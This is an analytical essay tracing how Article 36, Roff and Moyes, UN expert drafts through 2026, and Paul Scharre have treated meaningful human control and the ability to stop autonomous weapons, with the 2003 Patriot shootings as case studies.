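# Meaningful human control and the ability to stop an autonomous weapon: Article 36, Roff and Moyes, and Scharre

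## Meaningful human control as Article 36 first defined it

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Article 36, a small British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for the human control that it wanted the law to require over every individual attack. Diplomats took up the phrase the following year, when governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They still have not agreed what it means. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the CCW's 128 member states met in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons. In the same week, the International Committee of the Red Cross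 (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, used the phrase again in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to warn states that they must act now.

Part of the disagreement is over whether a weapon is under human control only if a person can still stop it after activation. Article 36 started from a different view, which takes a few terms to explain.

### Loops, attacks and ways of stopping

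The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is common but unofficial. After a meeting of experts, the ICRC (2014) noted that there was no internationally agreed definition. In a Commons debate in June 2013, however, the British Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt accepted the MP Nia Griffith's version of it as correct (Hansard, 2013). An autonomous weapon need not look like a robot. In a briefing for diplomats, Article 36 (2014) pointed out that the sensors, the targeting software and the weapon itself may be in different places, connected only by a communications link.

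People who write about these systems usually describe the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds a target and fires at it. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. A human who can neither approve nor stop engagements after activation is out of the loop.

Stopping a weapon can mean several things. In a real-time override, a person intervenes while the weapon is operating, soon enough to prevent a particular engagement. For example, an operator sees that what the sensor registered as a tank is a lorry, and aborts the shot. Deactivation switches the whole system off, which may come too late for a shot already under way. In self-deactivation, a built-in mechanism ends the weapon's operation without a human command, for example after a set time. This restricts what the weapon can do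 but doesn't give anyone a chance to reconsider. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an early example, the limits that a 1907 Hague convention put on how long unanchored sea mines could stay active.

In international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, "attack" means an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. For each attack, whoever plans or decides on it must verify that the target is military, judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and take precautions to spare civilians. One attack may include several shots at several objects, so a commander who orders fire on a column of tanks has presumably decided on one attack, however many tanks there are.

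### The British promise and the doctrine note

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded Article 36 in Oslo in January 2011. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* explains that this article obliges a state to determine whether using any weapon it develops or acquires would break international law in some or all circumstances.

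A promise in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 prompted the new phrase. According to Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), Lord West of Spithead asked whether Britain still saw merit in autonomous defences against missiles, aircraft and torpedoes, "even if it has a manual override". Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, replied that an automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, like the gearbox of a car, whereas a fully autonomous one relies on artificial intelligence and may not be fully predictable. He added that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control", but did not say what that control consisted of. He may have meant the override that Lord West had mentioned, or his own statement a few minutes earlier that naval personnel would always set the parameters of a defensive system in automatic mode.

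*JDN 2/11* (2011), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft published two years earlier, was less reassuring. It describes a hypothetical aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The note says it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human. This would be "entirely legal", according to the note, provided that the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of IHL and satisfied the rules of engagement.

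The Ministry hedged this at once. Testing and certifying such a system would be extremely expensive, proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine, and the Ministry had no current intention of taking humans out of the weapon command chain. For long missions in complex settings it even expected the legally responsible authority to supervise throughout, over a two-way data link. But it also kept the word "autonomous" for machines with a human level of situational understanding. Anything that followed rules, however complicated, counted as "automated". With that vocabulary a minister could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while the navy operated guns that found and fired at targets by themselves. (The Ministry has since withdrawn the note and replaced it, according to its page for *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems* (2011).)

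### The three requirements

Article 36 replied within weeks in *Killer Robots* (2013). The group welcomed the promise, compared it with the doctrine note and called British doctrine confused. It observed that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human has set any parameters. So if setting parameters is enough for human control, the promise does not rule out any weapon that anyone envisages.

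The group then listed three requirements for meaningful control over an individual attack: information, action and accountability. The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A human operator must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for it.

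Article 36's three requirements do not include the ability to stop the weapon after activation. Information and action concern the time up to activation, and accountability concerns what happens once the results are known, so a commander could meet all three with a weapon that nobody can recall. Article 36 did say that the requirements were "not necessarily limited to" these, so it did not rule out requiring a power to stop the weapon. Heather Roff, a scholar who began working with Moyes on the concept in 2014, also reads the early version as not requiring one. Looking back in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that Moyes's arguments "do not entail physical control over an autonomous weapon system" and remarks that slings and longbows were also out of anyone's physical control after release. Roff has a stake in how people read the concept,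 but the 2013 text supports her reading.

The Ministry had described proportionality as a problem that is "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 objected to the word "solve", because the law contains no formula for the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and states disagree about it. Article 36 argued that the rule requires a moral judgement from someone who is free to break it and chooses to comply. A machine that executes a program makes no such choice, so on this argument even software that judged better than a person would not remove the need for a human. The argument addresses who must judge, but not how long before the impact the judgement may come.

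### Why individual attacks

Article 36 called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". It accepted that one attack may cover several target objects, but wrote that control "will cease to be meaningful" if a system undertakes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. A machine therefore may not go from one such attack to the next on the basis of a single human decision. This limits how much can happen before a person has to think again, which is part of what one might have expected a stop button to do.

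Moyes later explained the worry behind it in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a 2016 background paper for Article 36. If commanders made their legal judgements only about a whole operation, they might approve it for its broad expected outcome even though it contained many actions that would each be unlawful if judged alone. Moyes feared that autonomy would encourage this by stretching what counts as one attack. If a weapon strikes each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles, and the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows, it seems reasonable to call that one attack. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, at some point it no longer does. Moyes conceded that the law alone does not locate that point, so the part of the formula that looks most exact depends on a term, "attack", whose limits nobody has fixed.

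### Weapons already in service

Some weapons in use in 2013 already chose their own targets in a limited sense. The Ministry defended the automatic mode of Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and of a related system used against rockets and mortar shells. It argued that a human could not respond fast enough and that the damage from leaving the system off justified the expected collateral damage. Article 36 instead reported the argument that such weapons are lawful because the operator understands how the sensor works and controls the context, meaning where or for how long the sensor operates. The group did not quite endorse this argument, and it complained that the Ministry had offered no guidance on how tight those limits must be.

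Article 36's reasoning is clearest in its 2014 briefing, which goes through the use of sensor-fuzed munitions step by step. The commander fires the munition over a chosen area. Its sensors search there for a set of features, such as the heat signature of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. After launch, the commander cannot control which object that is. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match, and neither the manufacturers nor the states that field these munitions had published which civilian objects could. The commander guards against hitting a school bus by knowing that none will be in the area. The commander can know this with some confidence if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, but hardly at all if the munition could roam for a day.

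This is hard to reconcile with the first requirement of 2013. A commander who fires a sensor-fuzed shell knows in general what will trigger it, but never learns why it selected a particular object. A strict reading of the demand for information about "any specific object" would rule the shell out. A more charitable reading is that knowing the target profile and the area is enough, and the 2014 briefing suggests this reading.

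Limits of this kind are not always enough. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, compares radar returns with a stored target signature until it finds a match or destroys itself, and its users can program it to accept targets only inside a designated area. According to research from the Peace Research Institute Oslo cited by Article 36, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor each engagement until impact, and Brimstone gained extra mechanisms for human oversight. Limits set before launch seem able to replace later supervision only where the commander can foresee who and what will be in the area.

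The British government settled on the answer that Article 36 had called insufficient. In the June 2013 debate, an MP asked Burt how existing automatic defences differed from fully autonomous weapons. According to Hansard, Burt replied that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". The two sides were closer than the rhetoric suggests, since neither insisted that a person control the weapon throughout. But Article 36 wanted the parameters tight enough for a person to foresee the effects of each attack, while the government did not say how tight they should be.

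### The phrase at the United Nations

Delegations from 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* recounts that the group proposed "meaningful human control" there as the focus of discussion. The chair's report, quoted in Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), noted that speakers in "many interventions" had found the idea potentially useful. By that November, even the British government said it was working on a definition, in an answer reproduced in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*.

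As the phrase spread, speakers began leaving out "over individual attacks", as UNIDIR observed in 2014. Some meant control over weapon systems, others control over their "critical functions" (the ICRC's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets), and others control over attacks. These meanings have different implications for stopping a weapon. Control over a weapon system naturally suggests being able to switch it off, and control over critical functions suggests a person involved in selecting each target, but control over an attack can be complete, at least in principle, when the commander fires. UNIDIR found that people also understood "meaningful" differently. It might refer to whether a human has time to "override or terminate an attack", while other people thought that reliable and predictable design could provide sufficient control without a human in the loop.

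### The charge of vagueness

The breadth of the phrase invites criticism. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, argues that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice" and that an abstract concept is of little use if it ignores how militaries operate. Her earlier paper, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), compared the phrase with "appropriate levels of human judgment", the American formula, and with "sufficient human control". It found many parallels and disputes mostly at the margins, so her objection is not that the rival labels are better.

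Moyes had answered the complaint about the word "meaningful" in his 2016 paper for Article 36. He began from two premises that he expected most people to accept: a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. He concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. "Meaningful" marks that threshold and leaves states to work out where it lies. "Appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it is general and because it implies human meaning rather than something administrative or technical, but he did not think the choice mattered much.

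This seems right as a defence of the adjective. UNIDIR pointed out that IHL treaties already contain terms they do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". It answers Ekelhof less well, because the commander Ekelhof describes still has to decide whether to fire. Roff reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", a means of getting states to the negotiating table, and a phrase can serve that purpose well without providing guidance on how to use a weapon.

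Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that the concept is redundant where it is clear. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that a requirement for information much like Article 36's only repeats what the law of war already demands of a commander. Article 36 had a good reply in the doctrine note, where the Ministry had read the existing law and concluded that an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensor data could be "entirely legal". If a government can read the law that way, there is reason to state the requirement for human control explicitly.

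But if "meaningful" only marks an open question, as the reply on vagueness holds, the word alone doesn't settle whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after activation. That depends on the elements people include in meaningful human control, and by 2016 Moyes's own list had grown to include a potential for timely intervention.

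## Timely intervention in Roff and Moyes's framework and in UN drafts

Moyes's longer list came out of his work with Roff. They presented it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) to the diplomats who met in Geneva that April for the CCW's third round of expert talks. They start from the same two premises as Moyes's own 2016 paper, that force needs some human control and that pressing "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding, does not provide it. Neither premise settles how far a person may be from the act, in distance or in time, and still control it. The second premise implies, though Roff and Moyes do not say so, that having a stop button is not enough for control, because a supervisor who could abort every shot but sees only a reassuring screen understands no more than the person who fires on cue.

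### The four elements

Roff and Moyes begin with what gives people control over technology in general, and only then turn to weapons. They arrive at four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human action and a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

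On their account, reliability includes failing gracefully, so that a malfunction does not turn into a catastrophe. Transparency means an operator can find out which goals and subgoals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did, through an interface that suits practical users, not just ideal ones in a laboratory. Predictability depends on the context as well as the machine. Software that fires at a given heat signature will behave identically in an empty desert and beside a busy road, with very different results. The user therefore needs information about the place and purpose of the attack as well as the weapon.

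Article 36 had already required information, human action and accountability in 2013. The demands on the technology and the mention of intervention are new.

How much of each element a weapon needs is unclear. Roff and Moyes introduce the four elements as things that enhance human control and call them neither definitive nor exhaustive, but by the end of the paper they say that sufficient amounts of all four together constitute meaningful human control. A tiny search area and excellent information might make up for the lack of a potential for intervention if that potential merely enhances control, but not if every weapon needs a sufficient amount of it. Roff and Moyes do not choose between these readings, and they expect states to decide politically how much is sufficient.

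They also divide human control into three layers, before, during and after hostilities. Designers, buyers and trainers determine in advance what kinds of control a weapon will allow. In combat, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Afterwards, institutions establish who was responsible. The first layer matters for stopping a weapon because an abort function is available only if designers include it. In 2016, Roff and Moyes saw no agreement on what form of control designers should build in.

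### Who or what may intervene

The element of timely action requires a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Roff and Moyes add that some systems may operate faster than people can, but should still have some feature for timely intervention "by either another system, process, or human". The timescale for timely intervention "may range from picoseconds to hours or days", depending on the technology, the context (including how much inadvertent harm is possible) and the structures of accountability.

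A picosecond is a trillionth of a second. The figure is presumably rhetorical, but it shows that Roff and Moyes did not equate timely intervention with a person overriding the weapon in real time. A second computer that cuts off the first would fit the wording, as would an automatic circuit breaker of the kind Scharre discusses.

In explaining the element, however, they say it is key that some person or persons be capable of action and intervention, and that investigators can identify those people if they fail to act. The two passages are compatible if people can intervene in advance. Roff and Moyes do expect different people to act at different points, for example in maintaining the technology or gathering information about the context, so perhaps an engineer who builds an automatic cut-off and a commander who sets it both count as intervening. But a cut-off responds only to conditions that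 someone thought of beforehand. It might reliably stop a munition that strays over a boundary, and do nothing when an ambulance pulls up beside a target inside the boundary, which a person watching might notice.

Roff and Moyes make a stronger demand under transparency. If a change in context or intent changes the user's goal, human control would require the system to be aligned with the new goal. Taken literally, this means that someone must be able to reach the weapon after activation, which would rule out every sensor-fuzed shell. Roff and Moyes probably did not intend this. They offer the elements as working tools for discussion, and they recognise that people already have only limited control over some existing weapons.

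Roff and Moyes also tie intervention to accountability. A commander is responsible for negligence only if he or she had effective control over subordinates and failed to prevent or punish a crime. Roff and Moyes want to apply this framework to autonomous weapons by treating them as tools, not agents. They cite Roff's comparison of near-term weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, where an operator who fails to train an animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty. The need for accountability does not by itself establish a need for an override, because the operator is at fault for the bad training even if nobody could have called the animal back. An override does make it easier to blame someone who could have stopped an attack and didn't.

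### Moyes's companion paper

Moyes is more cautious about intervention in the paper he wrote alone for Article 36. He says only that some capacity to intervene, for example to stop a system's independent operation, "may be necessary" for a system that operates over a longer period, because information about the context goes out of date. This information has little time to go out of date when a weapon finishes in two minutes.

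Moyes is stricter elsewhere in the same paper. Going through the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, he writes that there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, and he makes no exception for brief ones. This is consistent with the weaker passage if the attack consists of more than one shot. An artillery commander who learns that the target is a school can suspend the attack by holding back the remaining shells, even though those already in the air cannot be recalled. If the attack consists of one munition that searches for hours, there is nothing to hold back, so the capacity would have to be in the weapon, though Moyes does not spell this out.

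### From one attack to the next

The firmest rule in the joint paper is that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human makes a new legal judgement and then orders it to. This develops a rule that Article 36 set out in 2013. Roff and Moyes base their rule on Article 57, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that the drafters wanted people to judge each attack separately. These people must be at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law calls for such judgement, so approving a week's campaign does not give a general control over the strikes in it.

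Suppose a drone has orders to destroy a convoy of three military trucks. It may hit all three without further instructions, since one attack can include several targets. If it then detects another convoy ten kilometres away, it has to wait for a person to authorise a new attack. This rule is safer than an override when the radio link fails or the supervisor is distracted, because the drone does not start the second attack, whereas a machine with an override would continue until someone stopped it. The rule does not protect people near the first convoy if the situation there has changed since the commander gave the order. A state could also evade the rule by calling the strikes on both convoys a single attack, which is why Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to keep the concept of an attack at the tactical level.

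### Why area and time matter

Moyes argued for Article 36 that in equally complex environments a larger area and a longer time of operation necessarily mean less control. (He allowed that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.) Some invented numbers show how fast the effect grows. Suppose that civilian vehicles which the commander did not foresee appear at a rate of 0.3 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number during a mission is then

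0.3 × area in square kilometres × time in hours.

On a mission that covers 2 square kilometres and lasts 10 minutes, the expected number of these vehicles is 0.3 × 2 × 1/6 = 0.1. If they turn up independently of one another, the chance of meeting at least one is a little under 10 per cent. On a mission that covers 200 square kilometres and lasts 10 hours, the expected number is 0.3 × 200 × 10 = 600, which is 6,000 times as high because the area is 100 times as large and the time 60 times as long. Most of the 600 may be in no danger, since the weapon fires only at what matches its target signature, but the commander can't have considered any of them individually.

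The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a power to intervene adds. If a supervisor of the large mission receives a fresh picture of the whole area every 10 minutes and can halt the weapon each time, 10 unforeseen vehicles still turn up between pictures. To reduce that to 0.1, as in the small mission, the supervisor would need a new picture, and a decision, every six seconds. If the mission lasted 10 hours but covered only 2 square kilometres, a check every 10 minutes would be enough. Supervision can therefore compensate fairly easily for a long duration but only with great difficulty for a large area, so it makes sense that Roff and Moyes let "timely" depend on the context.

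Another reason duration reduces control, according to Moyes, is that the commander's intent may change after the attack starts. If a ceasefire begins while a weapon is still searching, a small search area doesn't help. Someone has to be able to call off the attack, unless the weapon happens to switch itself off in time.

### Target profiles

Article 36 later gave more prominence to what a weapon's sensors respond to. Its paper *Target profiles* (2020) takes up a term that Moyes had used in 2016 for the types of object that a system will identify as a target. The group proposed using target profiles to help define the weapons, and said that rules should apply to the profiles. It presented this proposal, which expands on its March 2019 statement to the UN experts, as consistent with its earlier writing on meaningful human control.

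Rules about profiles take effect before activation. A weapon that responds only to objects civilians do not have is safer for them whether or not anyone is watching it. This approach fits the 2013 requirements better than it fits the 2016 intervention element, because the weapon cannot detect that a tank's crew is trying to surrender unless someone has built that into its profile.

### The December 2025 draft

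UN drafts also include limits of this type. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked under the CCW on elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging whether it would be a treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus. According to the text, human judgement and control, appropriate to the context, "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should secure it through measures including limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously.

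Under another measure, States should ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a munition that switches itself off after 20 minutes satisfies the clause even if nobody can stop it before then. Even timely deactivation is a weaker requirement than a real-time override. The clause also does not require a person to do the deactivating, so in this respect it is as permissive as the 2016 framework.

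The draft is firmer on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A system can still qualify as one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. So the human element that the British government relied on in 2013 would not have exempted a weapon from the rules.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026. On the fourth day its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had already removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria said the removed paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The chair sent the four paragraphs after it, including those on the human role, to informal talks that evening.

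The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers any combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained hours before the adoption that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. A weapon that can find and kill a target without human intervention therefore falls within the category even when a supervisor can stop it.

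In den Bosch also distinguished a particular formation that the attackers themselves have identified from a class of targets within which the system picks its own objects. Only a system used in the second way clearly fits the characterisation. This distinction resembles Moyes's 2016 contrast between a group of vehicles in a known area and the same vehicles scattered over a wide one. Sari notes that in a network of sensors, processors and weapons, the components that work together to strike a target may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which of them make up the autonomous weapon. Anyone who wants to require deactivation then has to decide what a person should switch off.

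Reports that the final text dropped human control are partly right. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the published report with the June 2026 draft and describes a dispute over word order. The draft required "human judgement and control". The rival wording was "control and human judgement", in which "human" qualifies only the judgement. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the original order. The objection to the new order was that a machine might then exercise control without human involvement.

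Pakistan had explained the original phrase a year earlier. Human judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control meant the ability to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping one under way, or changing its method or target. Control also included setting limits on the area and duration of use, so even Pakistan's version did not depend only on the ability to stop an attack.

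The new order prevailed, and In den Bosch used it the following week when he presented the report to the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records him describing a requirement of control and human judgement, together with a specification of how people exercise them. The text still includes control, but "human" now modifies "judgement".

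The deletions matter more. According to Hankyoreh 21, the published report no longer contains the ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, the limit on the number of autonomous engagements, or the words predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Israel had objected to the ban, arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the user to foresee a weapon's effects. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the drafts and no delegation had questioned it. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for that, which seems right, as Roff and Moyes had asked only for predictability within understood parameters.

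IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, attributes several deletions to American and Russian diplomats, who spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They reportedly also removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the text also lost a clause barring changes to a weapon's targets or mission parameters without human approval. Some version of that clause was probably still in the text on the last afternoon, because the United Nations transcript shows Turkey stating then that paragraph 36(D) did not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

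A timer alone would have satisfied the December wording of the deactivation clause, whether or not the clause survived that night. The limit on engagements did more to preserve human control, because it restricted how much a weapon could do between human decisions. Of the provisions in the drafts, it came closest to Roff and Moyes's rule against moving from attack to attack.

Governments already interpret the remaining text differently. Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, a position Roff and Moyes could have agreed with. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, it called human control important but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. On that view, a state could decide whether its weapons need an off switch. Human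 Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Two more years

The Review Conference in November 2026 did not take that step. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WNYC, describes the compromise: states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The negotiators could still write a clause that requires a person to be able to stop the weapon, but governments might have no legal obligation to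 follow it.

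## Supervised autonomy, flash war and circuit breakers in Scharre's Army of None

Even a binding clause of that kind would protect people only if the person with the power to stop a weapon could notice a mistake and act in time. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who has worked on this problem, fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and then became a policy analyst at the Pentagon. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, he led the team there that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre (2018) argues in *Army of None* that militaries should embrace the technology where it makes war more precise and humane, but without giving up human judgement.

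### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

When *Army of None* came out, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could operate under human supervision. Crews usually approve each shot and switch to an automatic mode only when missiles may arrive too fast for them to do so. One such weapon is Aegis, the network of radars, computers and missiles that protects American warships. Klare (2018) explains in his review of the book that Aegis, in its "auto-special" mode, launches missiles on its own at whatever it identifies as a hostile plane or missile, and that the crew can abort the strike.

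The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the operator supervises, and the system fires unless the operator halts it. The same people use the same screens in both modes, but if they are confused or slow, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches a missile in automatic mode.

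Scharre accepts some weapons that nobody can recall after launch. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared a homing missile to a police dog sent after a fleeing suspect, because the missile has little freedom in space or time. He was more worried about weapons like the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can spend up to two and a half hours searching hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars. The person who launches it doesn't need to know where the radars are.

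### Moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre wants people involved for two reasons, which call for different kinds of control. The first is moral. His sniper team in Afghanistan once watched a girl of five or six circle their position with a couple of goats while she reported on the team to the Taliban by radio. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her. Nobody on the team suggested it, but he says a machine programmed only to follow the law would have killed her. The example supports having a person decide before a weapon fires, because an override would have saved the girl only if a supervisor had been looking at the right moment.

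The second reason is safety. Software copes badly with situations that its designers did not foresee, and people adapt better. Scharre told the Harvard International Review, in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that human involvement therefore adds a layer of protection against accidents. His favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov distrusted new equipment and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, but told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

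Petrov's example supports human control, but it supports supervised autonomy less. His doubts were useful because the Soviet system waited for people to act on the alarm. A weapon in automatic mode fires unless its supervisor stops it, so a supervisor who is unsure and hesitates in effect lets it fire.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two incidents early in the Iraq war show what happens when crews have to judge a machine's output under pressure. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute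 to decide whether to engage. They fired and killed both airmen in an RAF Tornado descending towards its base.

The British inquiry found many causes. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew had poor information about the surrounding airspace. They had also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that the Patriot crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

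The crew had a minute, which was enough time to press a button, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol. According to the Ministry, they launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring a human to approve every engagement would not have saved the Tornado.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

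An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight bias. Either way, the standby arrangement was a sensible improvised safeguard, and it failed when someone who misunderstood the machine's state removed it.

The two shootings were among the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, nevertheless called the system a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review, because it had destroyed eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. The board noted that operators had learned to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. A hypothetical example shows why this trust was dangerous in 2003. Suppose friendly aircraft pass a Patriot radar 10,000 times and the computer mistakes one in 5,000 for a missile, causing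 two false alarms. If nine real missiles arrive, 2 of the 11 alarms are false, even though the computer is right about 99.98 per cent of the aircraft. In an attack by 200 missiles, the same two errors would be about 1 per cent of the alarms. A crew that has seen the computer identify thousands of tracks correctly may not notice that an alarm is much less reliable when real missiles are rare.

### Why supervisors intervene badly

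John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of the shootings. The study began when a general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Patriot Wars*, for which Scharre wrote the preface, is Hawley's personal account of that work and of more than 35 years with the system.

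Hawley's main finding is that automation leaves people with a harder job. They have less to do from moment to moment, so their attention drifts and their skills fade. When something unusual happens, they must work out what the machine is doing and why before they can correct it. Long periods of success also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army made these problems worse by cutting training and assigning less experienced crews. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably.

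He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, which makes his diagnosis more convincing than one made only in hindsight. But he doesn't want to abolish automatic mode, because if many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who distrust the machine and insist on checking every shot may be overwhelmed. He recommends teaching crews that the system is fallible and training them on difficult cases instead of drills.

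In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied in detail how people and machines interacted in four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators often lacked the time, understanding of the system and knowledge of the wider situation needed to question its output. The crew of the Iranian Tor-M1 that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts conclude that human control over particular targeting decisions has become meaningless in some situations, and that states have quietly come to accept this as normal.

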